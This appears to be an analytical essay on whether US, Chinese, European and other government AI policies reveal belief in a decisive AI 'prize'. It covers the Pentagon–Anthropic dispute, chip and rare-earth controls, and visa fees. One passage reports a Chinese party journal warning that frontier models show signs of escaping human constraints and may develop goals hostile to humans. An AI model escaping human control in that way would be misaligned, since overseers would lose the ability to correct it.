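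In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar language into every AI contract.

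Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that did not raise such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

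Officials would have struggled to carry out the second threat. A supplier can refuse a rated order from a buyer who rejects its regular terms, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of them. Courts have never settled whether the Act can force an AI company to change such terms. The two threats also contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other implied that it was a danger.

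Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

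Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. The law also gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

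The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, under a broader law from 2018. By two votes to one, the judges accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the majority held that this could count as manipulating the product whatever the company's motives. The majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as covering deceptive acts such as sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses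 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The second ruling left one of the designations in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

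### Control of a technology or authority over a contractor

One interpretation is that the government saw AI as a decisive technology and would not let a private company limit its use. Hegseth demanded full access to Claude and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. A government that expected AI to give its owner overwhelming power might regard a company with a veto as a rival. It might prefer a slightly weaker model from a more obedient supplier.

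But the demands described in the court's ruling concern how the military could use a finished product. A government trying to win a decisive prize would most want priority access to Anthropic's computers and a say in what it trained next, and the demands included neither. Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance also have little to do with building the most advanced AI first. Of Hegseth's actions, the threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this interpretation best, but he did not carry it out.

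The Pentagon may instead have wanted the authority it expects over any contractor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. An air force would object if the maker of its aircraft could choose the missions, but that objection wouldn't show that it expected aircraft to bring permanent supremacy. The Pentagon's use of the same language for every AI contract fits this explanation, as does Hegseth's remark about other suppliers.

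Ordinary contractual authority doesn't explain why the response was so severe, though. A dissatisfied customer can let a contract expire, but the Pentagon used a security law that, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out, is rarely invoked, and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from thousands of companies. Lin's finding of retaliation explains the severity better. The appeals court rejected that finding under the other law, but the president's posts about a "woke" company support it. Officials could assert contractual authority or want to punish a critic without believing in a decisive prize.

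The boycott could have hurt the United States in the AI race as well as Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in place, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Suppose officials thought crippling a leading developer would lower the country's chance of winning the prize by half a percentage point, and valued the boycott's example to other contractors at $5 billion. The boycott would then have made sense only if they valued the prize at less than $1 trillion.

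They may have expected Anthropic's customers and researchers to move to OpenAI or Google. In that case the country would have lost little, and the boycott sets no such limit. They may also have been bluffing to get better terms, which would explain Michael's email. But a firm believer in the prize would hesitate to take even a small risk with one of the few companies that could win it. The episode is therefore moderate evidence against the belief. Most of that evidence comes from the attempted boycott, since the Pentagon could replace Claude in its own systems fairly easily.

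Officials soon returned to Anthropic. Lin's ruling says that in April, while the company was still fighting the designations in court, senior White House officials discussed working with it on its new Mythos model. The ruling also cites news reports that the NSA began using the model at about the same time.

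## The same levers in China, Europe and smaller states

Governments that can't hope to win a decisive AI prize are a useful comparison group for the United States. Malaysia, for example, will not build the most capable AI before the United States or China. Its Δp, the amount by which a policy would raise its chance of winning, is close to zero, so the prize adds almost nothing to the benefit side of the adoption inequality, however highly Malaysia values it. If Malaysia adopts a policy, the ordinary benefits must exceed the felt cost.

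Countries that don't believe in a decisive AI prize show how often governments adopt a policy without that belief, which puts a ceiling on the policy's likelihood ratio. If six in ten of these countries speed up permits for data centres, the ratio is at most 100/60, or about 1.7, even if every country that does believe in the prize speeds them up too. If only one in twenty did, the ratio could be as high as 20. This reasoning works less well for policies that most countries couldn't adopt if they tried. Few countries design AI chips or refine rare metals, so few can ban their export, whatever they believe.

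### Rare earths as a bargaining tool

China's nearest equivalent to the American chip controls is its licensing of exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, including two used in the magnets of electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and extended its control to goods made abroad with Chinese material, much as the United States does for chips made with American technology.

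Beijing suspended the October measures for a year after a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. On November 9, 2026, the day before that pause ran out, it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. The April licences stayed in force. China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until January 27, though American military users still can't buy them, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

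Foreign manufacturers bear most of the cost of China's rare earth export controls, though Chinese exporters also lose some sales. The timing of the controls closely follows the trade talks. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that the two governments formalised the longer truce shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet. China also reportedly withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. A government with that history would probably have used the metals against American tariffs even if it thought AI was unimportant. The controls are therefore very weak evidence that China believes in a decisive AI prize, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

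The American remote-access rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and threatened the computing power that China's best developers rent abroad. Five days later, China extended the gallium suspension anyway. If Beijing were convinced that computing power would soon settle a permanent contest, it would have had good reason to retaliate, and its gallium controls were a powerful way to do so. Its restraint is only weak evidence against that belief, because it may be saving the controls for January, when both suspensions end.

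### Turning down better chips

When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies needed official approval to buy the chips. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin, 2026) noted that remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested China had not yet bought any. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, July 2026) described direct pressure on large AI companies to use more domestic chips.

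This policy slows the companies' work and raises their expenses. Their models and tools rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so changing to Huawei's Ascend processors means rebuilding much of what they have. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) reports one researcher's estimate that the move could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and expense. At that rate, a six-month project would take at least nine months. Three extra months is about as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which Graylin puts at two to three months.

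A government that accepts this delay must expect to have enough time to make up for it. Suppose a Chinese developer works at two-thirds of its normal speed for three years, until domestic chips catch up, and then works 25 percent faster than it would have if it still relied on the chips Washington agreed to sell. It loses a year of progress in the first three years and needs another four to recover it, so refusing Nvidia's chips leaves the developer ahead only if the contest lasts more than seven years.

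Beijing might instead expect Washington to cut off the chips soon, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Suppose the cutoff comes after one year and slows an unprepared developer to a third of its normal speed. After two years, that developer has done 1⅓ years' worth of work, the same as one that switched to domestic chips at the start. In an 18-month contest, like Gan's takeoff, the developer that kept buying from Nvidia would still be ahead. So even a government certain of this cutoff would have reason to refuse the chips only if it expected the contest to last more than two years.

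Beijing gave up less by this refusal than it seems, however, because Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It could reserve the home market for Huawei while China's leading laboratories trained their models abroad. The American rule has now cut off much of that access. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. The developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot warns that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. If Beijing keeps restricting H200 imports now, it will be giving up much more than before, and that would be better evidence that it expects a long contest.

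Washington offered China H200 chips and Beijing held back, which is strange behavior for two countries in a short race. If the chips raised China's chance of winning at America's expense, Washington should have withheld them and Beijing should have wanted them. Both positions make sense if officials on each side accept Lutnick's argument about dependence and expect a long contest.

### Cheap power and compute vouchers

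Chinese chips are also 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Wccftech, and technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of electricity. By November 2025 the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on domestic chips, but not for those with foreign chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

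A chip that is 30 percent less efficient than an H20 needs about 1.43 times as much electricity for the same work, and one that is 50 percent less efficient needs twice as much. At half price, that electricity costs between 71 and 100 percent of what a data centre would pay to run H20s at the full rate. The discount therefore removes the electricity cost disadvantage of using Chinese chips but does little more.

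Tom's Hardware puts the subsidised price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. If the discount is also 5.6 cents, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year saves about $49 million. The provinces also offer cash incentives that could reportedly cover a year's running costs. Local governments pay for this support, so it is closer to an ordinary subsidy than to a lever and costs national leaders little. Trivium China (2025) interprets the discounts as an attempt to use abundant power to make up for a shortage of advanced chips. But a government that wanted only the fastest possible AI progress would have given cheap power to every AI data centre, including those with Nvidia chips.

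Compute vouchers, which Chinese cities began offering in 2024, have even less to do with a decisive prize. They help start-ups rent computing power while the largest companies keep most of the country's Nvidia hardware for themselves, according to TechPowerUp. A typical voucher was worth $140,000 to $280,000. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the larger sum rents about 13 advanced chips for a year. That is enough to adapt an existing model for a business, but training a frontier model takes far more.

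### Keeping researchers at home

China's travel restrictions fit a belief in the prize better than any of its other policies. In 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, but did not formally ban it (GZERO Media, *China warns AI executives over US travel*). By May 2026, some of the top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Employers were asking senior researchers to hand in their passports (The Next Web, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*).

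Beijing also told Meta in April to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and barred Manus's founders from leaving China. Fortune (2026) suggests that such measures could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep good people. The measures hurt researchers most, but a government that wanted to win would also worry about driving away the people it needs.

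The policy singles out people at the frontier, which ordinary industrial policy rarely does. But the Chinese state has held the passports of academics and executives at state-owned companies for years, so extending the practice to a newly important industry was a smaller step for China than it would be for the United States. Officials also reportedly feared that the United States might detain researchers to use as leverage in negotiations. Given these other explanations, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of belief in a decisive prize seems generous.

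Secrecy can't fully explain why Beijing collected the researchers' passports either, because Chinese companies give away much of what those researchers know. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) have published the full weights of leading models, and Graylin adds that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed technical papers alongside their models. If Beijing thought this knowledge could win a permanent advantage, it would have stopped the publications before it collected the passports. A more convincing explanation is that it wants to stop researchers from taking jobs abroad.

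### What Chinese policy texts ask for

Most official Chinese texts treat AI as something to use throughout the economy. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 promotes AI in fields such as manufacturing, science and public services. *China's AI+ Economy* (Digital Watch, 2026) gives the plan's targets as 70 percent adoption of tools such as AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke points out that the plan mentions neither chips nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

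China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is one of 52 references to AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, according to Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the call takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The wording suggests no particular timetable. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the same connotations as "AGI" in English.

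According to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the plan is much more emphatic about self-reliance and calls on the state to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve it. That matches what Beijing has done about Nvidia. Chorzempa also finds military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition" in the plan, so its rhetoric is fairly similar to Washington's.

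On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more alarming essay, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* repeated the warning eleven days later in a shorter web version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). According to *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

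Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion already accepts half of the case for a decisive prize, that AI will become extraordinarily powerful. But Qing Yuan describes a danger that no country could contain alone, and does not mention a winner who would control the result. The essay recommends technical monitoring, firm safety limits and international cooperation, starting with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and public health. It criticises unilateral export controls and asks governments to leave room for AI to help the "real economy", but does not propose slowing down.

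Chinese officials have not been consistent about these risks. In September, China had dismissed similar warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Publishing the essay also required almost no sacrifice, and its attack on export controls served Beijing's interests. Better evidence may come from what the two governments do about the "joint guardrails" that Trump said on November 20 he and Xi had agreed to pursue.

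### The argument over China's aims

China specialists disagree about whether Beijing is racing towards AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners. He traces their interest to a Politburo session that Xi led in 2018 and points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that the story of a race is misleading and that Chinese strategy gives priority to long-term development.

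Analysts disagree partly because they are describing different people. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about AGI. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews, Chorzempa says that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe. Sheehan, describing the political leadership in the same collection, says that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps a huge number of industries. Both could be right, but companies and the state are getting harder to separate, since DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

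They may also mean different things by AGI. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. A government can work hard on AGI in this sense and still see it as better factory equipment.

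Even Johnson does not describe a decisive prize. He expects success to let China catch up with American companies and bring AGI under the Party's control. Those would be large gains, but they would not leave other countries permanently behind. Beijing has also not publicly gathered the country's chips and researchers into a single national project like the one that built its nuclear weapons. Its policies on Nvidia support the sceptics' view of timing, while the travel restrictions lend some support to Johnson's view of how much the state values its researchers.

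Sheehan says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. If that paraphrase is fair, a U.S. cabinet member has fully asserted that AI offers a decisive prize, and has done so more clearly than anyone else in this debate. Sheehan doubts Bessent's claim and says that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

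### European rules and British growth zones

The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a single set of AI rules that overrides most local ones. The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which generally stops the 27 member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. The EU did this mainly so that companies could sell the same product in every member state, as it has done for toys and medical devices. Preemption is therefore a normal policy for a large market that doesn't expect to win a decisive prize.

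The same is true of relaxing rules to improve competitiveness. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The proposal moves the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also reduces paperwork for smaller companies. Zhou reports that only 13 percent of EU companies use AI, so European officials have reason to worry about slow adoption whether or not there is a race.

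The delay does not cover the most capable models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

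European officials could believe in a decisive prize and still regulate with these powers. Europe has almost no chance of winning, so regulation can hardly reduce its chances. Most of the companies officials could fine are American, so strict rules place little burden on Europe's own developers. The main risk officials see is that Washington will retaliate or that companies will release their models later in Europe.

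Britain has copied the American approach to data centres more closely. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, where developers would get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first and later added north-east England. But in April 2026, OpenAI paused a project in the north-east that was to use between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. Zhou attributes the pause to industrial electricity prices about four times those in the United States and to waits of three to eight years for a grid connection.

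A British data centre full of OpenAI's chips would have brought investment to a region that has lost much of its heavy industry, and perhaps given British companies better access to computing power, but it would not have made Britain the winner of a decisive prize. American politicians expect the same benefits from Paducah and Portsmouth.

### Malaysia and the limits of the comparison

In 2023, Malaysia's main power company, Tenaga Nasional, opened a fast track that aims to connect data centres to high-voltage power in about a year. Much of the construction is in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and foreign companies own or rent a large part of it. Malaysia gains jobs, electricity sales and tax revenue, and can do so whichever country leads in AI.

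Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit to send advanced American AI chips on to other countries. It doesn't make such chips and isn't protecting a lead, but it wants the United States to keep selling them. The Netherlands requires licences to export the most advanced chipmaking machines, largely because American officials pressed it to. Some governments adopt export controls like these because a country that could plausibly win the AI prize asked them to, so these governments are a poorer guide to what an independent government that doesn't believe in the prize would do.

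The table below treats only the United States and China as plausible winners. Policies that attract investment or create a larger market appear almost everywhere, so they can't have a high likelihood ratio. The policies that only a plausible winner has adopted all restrict someone's access to chips, models or foreign travel, and none appears in both countries. This is partly because the United States has better chips to withhold and China has more reason to fear losing its researchers. With only two countries in this group, a policy's rarity isn't enough to show that it reveals belief in the prize. Each restriction still has to pass the earlier tests of who bears the burden and what else might explain it.

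| Lever | United States | China | EU and UK | Malaysia | Where found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster building or grid connection for data centres | Yes | Yes, in planned computing hubs | Yes, in UK Growth Zones | Yes | Common to all |
| Subsidies for computing | Research access and partnerships | Vouchers and cheap power | EU fund of €20 billion for large AI centres | Tax breaks | Common to all |
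| Export controls on important inputs or chips | AI chips | Rare earths and other minerals | Dutch chipmaking machines | Permits for re-exporting American AI chips | Common to all, partly under US pressure |
| One set of AI rules for the whole market | Attempted | National rules | EU AI Act | Not a major dispute | Widespread |
| Limits on a rival's use of rented chips abroad | Since November 2026 | No | No | No | Plausible winner only |
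| Ban on foreigners using a finished model | For 18 days in June 2026 | No known case | No | No | Plausible winner only |
| Limits on buying better foreign chips | No | Yes | No | No | Plausible winner only |
| Travel limits on private AI researchers | No | Yes | No | No | Plausible winner only |

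## Why governments regulate rather than spend

Even governments with no hope of winning a decisive AI prize use many of these policies, so a government may prefer rules to spending for reasons that have little to do with AI. It may want to hide the cost from voters, act without the legislature, keep the freedom to change its mind, or please a company that gains from the rule. A fifth explanation is that AI companies have plenty of money but lack the permission they need to build. Only this explanation would give a government that firmly believes in the prize a reason to spend very little.

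### Costs outside the budget

Regulated companies provide some services at a loss, sometimes indefinitely, and cover the loss with profits from other services. A telephone company, for example, might overcharge customers in cities to keep phones cheap in remote villages. The regulator is in effect raising a tax and spending it, but neither step appears in the public accounts. Posner (1971), in *Taxation by Regulation*, pointed out that economists' earlier theories, in which regulators either imitated competition or protected companies from it, do not explain this practice. Congress later used a similar method to give schools and libraries cheap internet access, charging telephone companies instead of raising general taxes.

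*What Do Regulators Value?* tests Posner's theory by assuming that a regulator maximises a weighted average of consumers' gains, the profits a company shares with the regulator, and the profits the company keeps. Nobody can observe the weights, so the study infers them from the regulator's behaviour. This is similar to inferring V from the adoption inequality, and it has the same weakness, because the answer depends on having listed the right motives.

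If governments choose rules over spending because the costs of rules are hidden, they should regulate most when many people each lose a little. The emergency orders for old power plants fit this well, since they add so little to each household's bills. Chip controls fit it badly, because the H20 ban cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and the company knew who was responsible and could complain to the president directly.

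### Powers a president already has

A president needs Congress to appropriate money, but Congress has already passed many laws that let presidents regulate alone. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports after the Commerce Department reports that they threaten national security. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) followed a report from the Commerce Secretary. Immigration law lets the president restrict foreigners' entry if he finds it would harm the country. In September 2025, Trump used that power to demand $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire foreigners for skilled jobs (*Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Federal Register, 2025).

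If this explanation is right, rules should be most common where Congress has delegated power, and presidents should often stretch that power. Both have happened. Trump imposed tariffs, export controls and the visa fee on his own, while preemption of state AI laws needed a statute and stalled. On June 8, 2026, a federal judge in Boston struck down the visa fee as a tax Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). Trump still renewed the fee proclamation in September for another year.

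A bold rule and a small budget may reflect different people's decisions, because the president issues the rule and Congress sets the budget. A president who believes in the prize might regulate because he can't get the money to spend. This explanation applies only if he has asked Congress for far more than it gave him.

### Keeping the option to change course

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that anyone who makes an irreversible investment gives up the option of waiting for better information. The value of that option is part of the investment's cost.

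A rule that the government can lift may be a better choice than spending, even if the rule looks more expensive. Suppose a government sees an even chance that AI offers a decisive prize and expects to find out within a year. It can spend $10 billion on a computing centre that it can't resell, or it can impose a rule that helps its chances just as much but costs $3 billion a year for five years. The rule would cost $15 billion in total, but if the government learns after a year that there is no prize, it can lift the rule and save $12 billion. The rule's expected cost is therefore $3 billion plus half of $12 billion, or $9 billion, which is slightly less than the computing centre's $10 billion.

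Governments that think this way should give their rules expiry dates and revise them as they learn more. The visa proclamation has this form. It was to expire after 12 months unless Trump extended it, and it required four cabinet members to advise him, soon after the next visa lottery, on whether to do so. The reversals of chip controls look less like learning, because they followed lobbying and trade talks more closely than any discovery about AI.

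Lifting a rule doesn't always undo its effects, either. A Chinese company that has rebuilt its software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia, and an engineer who has moved to Canada may stay there. Flexibility is also most useful to people who are undecided and have time to wait. Someone convinced that an 18-month takeoff was about to begin would see little value in being able to reconsider in a year. If American leaders prefer rules in large part because rules keep their options open, they are probably unsure about the prize or expect it to be a long way off.

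### Companies that want the rule

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry with political influence often prefers a helpful rule to cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, while a rule can keep them out. Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) reviewed the broader idea that governments regulate in response to interest groups trying to raise their members' incomes. Posner thought the economists' version was the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

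Preemption fits the theory well, since technology investors are funding a campaign for it. The original chip controls don't, because Nvidia, the biggest and best-connected company they affected, opposed them. Nvidia's influence explains the later exceptions better than it explains the controls.

The theory may also explain the form of some tariffs. In Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describes a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. A large chipmaker can promise a new factory in return for an exemption, but a small one usually can't.

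### When money is plentiful and permission is scarce

In July, Fortune (2026) put the projected 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $724 billion. By October, the companies' own plans totaled as much as $740 billion. A $10 billion subsidy for equipment would raise this spending by at most 1.4 percent, and by less if the companies used it for purchases they had already planned. Rules that let them make 5 percent of their investments a year earlier would bring forward $37 billion, at almost no cost to the treasury.

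This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the rules, because the companies would have spent the $37 billion anyway, a year later. If equipment lasts five years, the subsidy provides $10 billion of extra equipment for five years, or 50 billion dollar-years, while the faster permits provide $37 billion of extra equipment for one year, or 37 billion dollar-years. The subsidy therefore provides more over a long contest. But if the contest ends after 18 months, the subsidy has provided only 15 billion dollar-years, and the permits have provided more than twice as much.

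Better permitting rules have the clearest advantage over a subsidy in a short race, provided they work quickly, which American permitting policy has not done so far. If better rules brought forward only 1 percent of the investment, or $7.4 billion, the subsidy would do more even in an 18-month race.

A government that believed firmly in the prize could still have good reason to spend little. If it valued the prize at $30 trillion, it should pay $10 billion for anything that raised its chance of winning by more than a thirtieth of a percentage point, but public money might not achieve even that small an increase. If electricity is the bottleneck, for example, chips the government pays for will wait for a grid connection like everyone else's.

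This argument depends on investors continuing to fund AI. By late July, Fortune reports, Microsoft's shares had fallen 21 percent in 2026 on concerns that it was falling behind despite its heavy spending, and Meta's had fallen almost 10 percent as investors questioned its AI investments. If private funding stopped, a government that believed in the prize would have to replace much of it. A government's response to a crash in AI shares would therefore be much better evidence of its beliefs than its actions during a boom.

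### What companies leave unfunded

Even in a boom, companies pay only for what benefits them, and security is the clearest case. A company that would lose $20 billion if a rival stole its best model should pay up to $500 million to cut the risk of theft from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In the earlier example, the same precautions raised the country's chance of winning by half a percentage point. To a government that valued the prize at $30 trillion, that increase would be worth $150 billion, 300 times the most the company should pay. The government could force the company to take the precautions, but it would get more cooperation if it shared the cost.

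Companies also underfund basic research, because the results may take decades to become useful and competitors can often copy them. Governments can remove obstacles to research by changing rules, but they can't mandate discoveries. Many military uses of AI have no private customers, so they depend on government purchases.

Because private capital is abundant, a government that believes in a decisive AI prize need not pay for data centres, but it would still need to pay for security, basic research and defence. Its AI budget could be small overall and still generous in these areas. Public American figures show little sign of such generosity. The bureau that enforces chip controls has a budget of about $235 million, and the Genesis Mission began with a little over $320 million. Secret defence and security programmes may be larger.

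### A $100,000 fee for foreign talent

Admitting more AI researchers costs the government little and requires no new power lines. The newcomers pay taxes, and a researcher who leaves a Chinese laboratory for an American one strengthens the United States while weakening China. The editor's introduction to *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) cites an economics paper by Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, which suggests that encouraging skilled immigration is among the most efficient ways to support innovation. Because the policy is so cheap and plainly useful, rejecting it would reveal more about whether a government believes in a decisive AI prize than adopting it would.

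Trump made it more expensive to hire foreign talent by imposing a $100,000 fee on H-1B visas. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 per visa, according to Raymond. Trump justified the fee by saying that companies were using the visas to replace Americans with cheaper workers, particularly in information technology. He also argued that this discouraged Americans from entering science and so put the country's leadership at risk.

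The leading AI companies coped easily with the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) compares applications in the first quarter of 2026 with those a year earlier. Nvidia's rose by 19 percent, OpenAI's more than tripled, and Anthropic's went from about 10 to nearly 60, while those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft fell steeply. If the fee had applied to all of Nvidia's roughly 765 applications, the company would have owed $76.5 million, less than 1 percent of its research budget. It actually owed much less, because the fee mostly spares people already in the United States.

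The fee may even have helped AI laboratories hire foreign graduates of American universities. A graduate already in the country on a student visa would not owe it, and applications in the annual visa lottery fell from 343,981 to 211,600. If the government drew 85,000 winners at random, that drop would raise an applicant's chance from about 25 percent to 40 percent. Trump also ordered new rules to favour highly paid applicants, which AI researchers usually are.

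Large outsourcing companies, one of the main targets of the fee, submitted about 23,000 fewer applications, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). That is about a sixth of the total decline, so most of it came from other employers. Small companies had the most trouble paying, and a start-up with an important new idea may need a foreign specialist as much as OpenAI does. The administration has since proposed a second fee of $103,265 that would also cover lottery winners who are already in the country. If both took effect, a small company would pay over $200,000 in fees for one engineer from abroad. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an economist's warning that the new fee could push jobs overseas.

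Less is known about how many people have left. *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* (Bramwell, 2026) describes fees and delays driving some employees of companies such as Google and IBM out of the country. Anthropic told prospective investors that immigration restrictions might make it harder to recruit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). It also warned that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff because of its views on AI regulation (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Companies tell investors about remote risks as well as likely ones, so neither warning proves that Anthropic has lost anyone.

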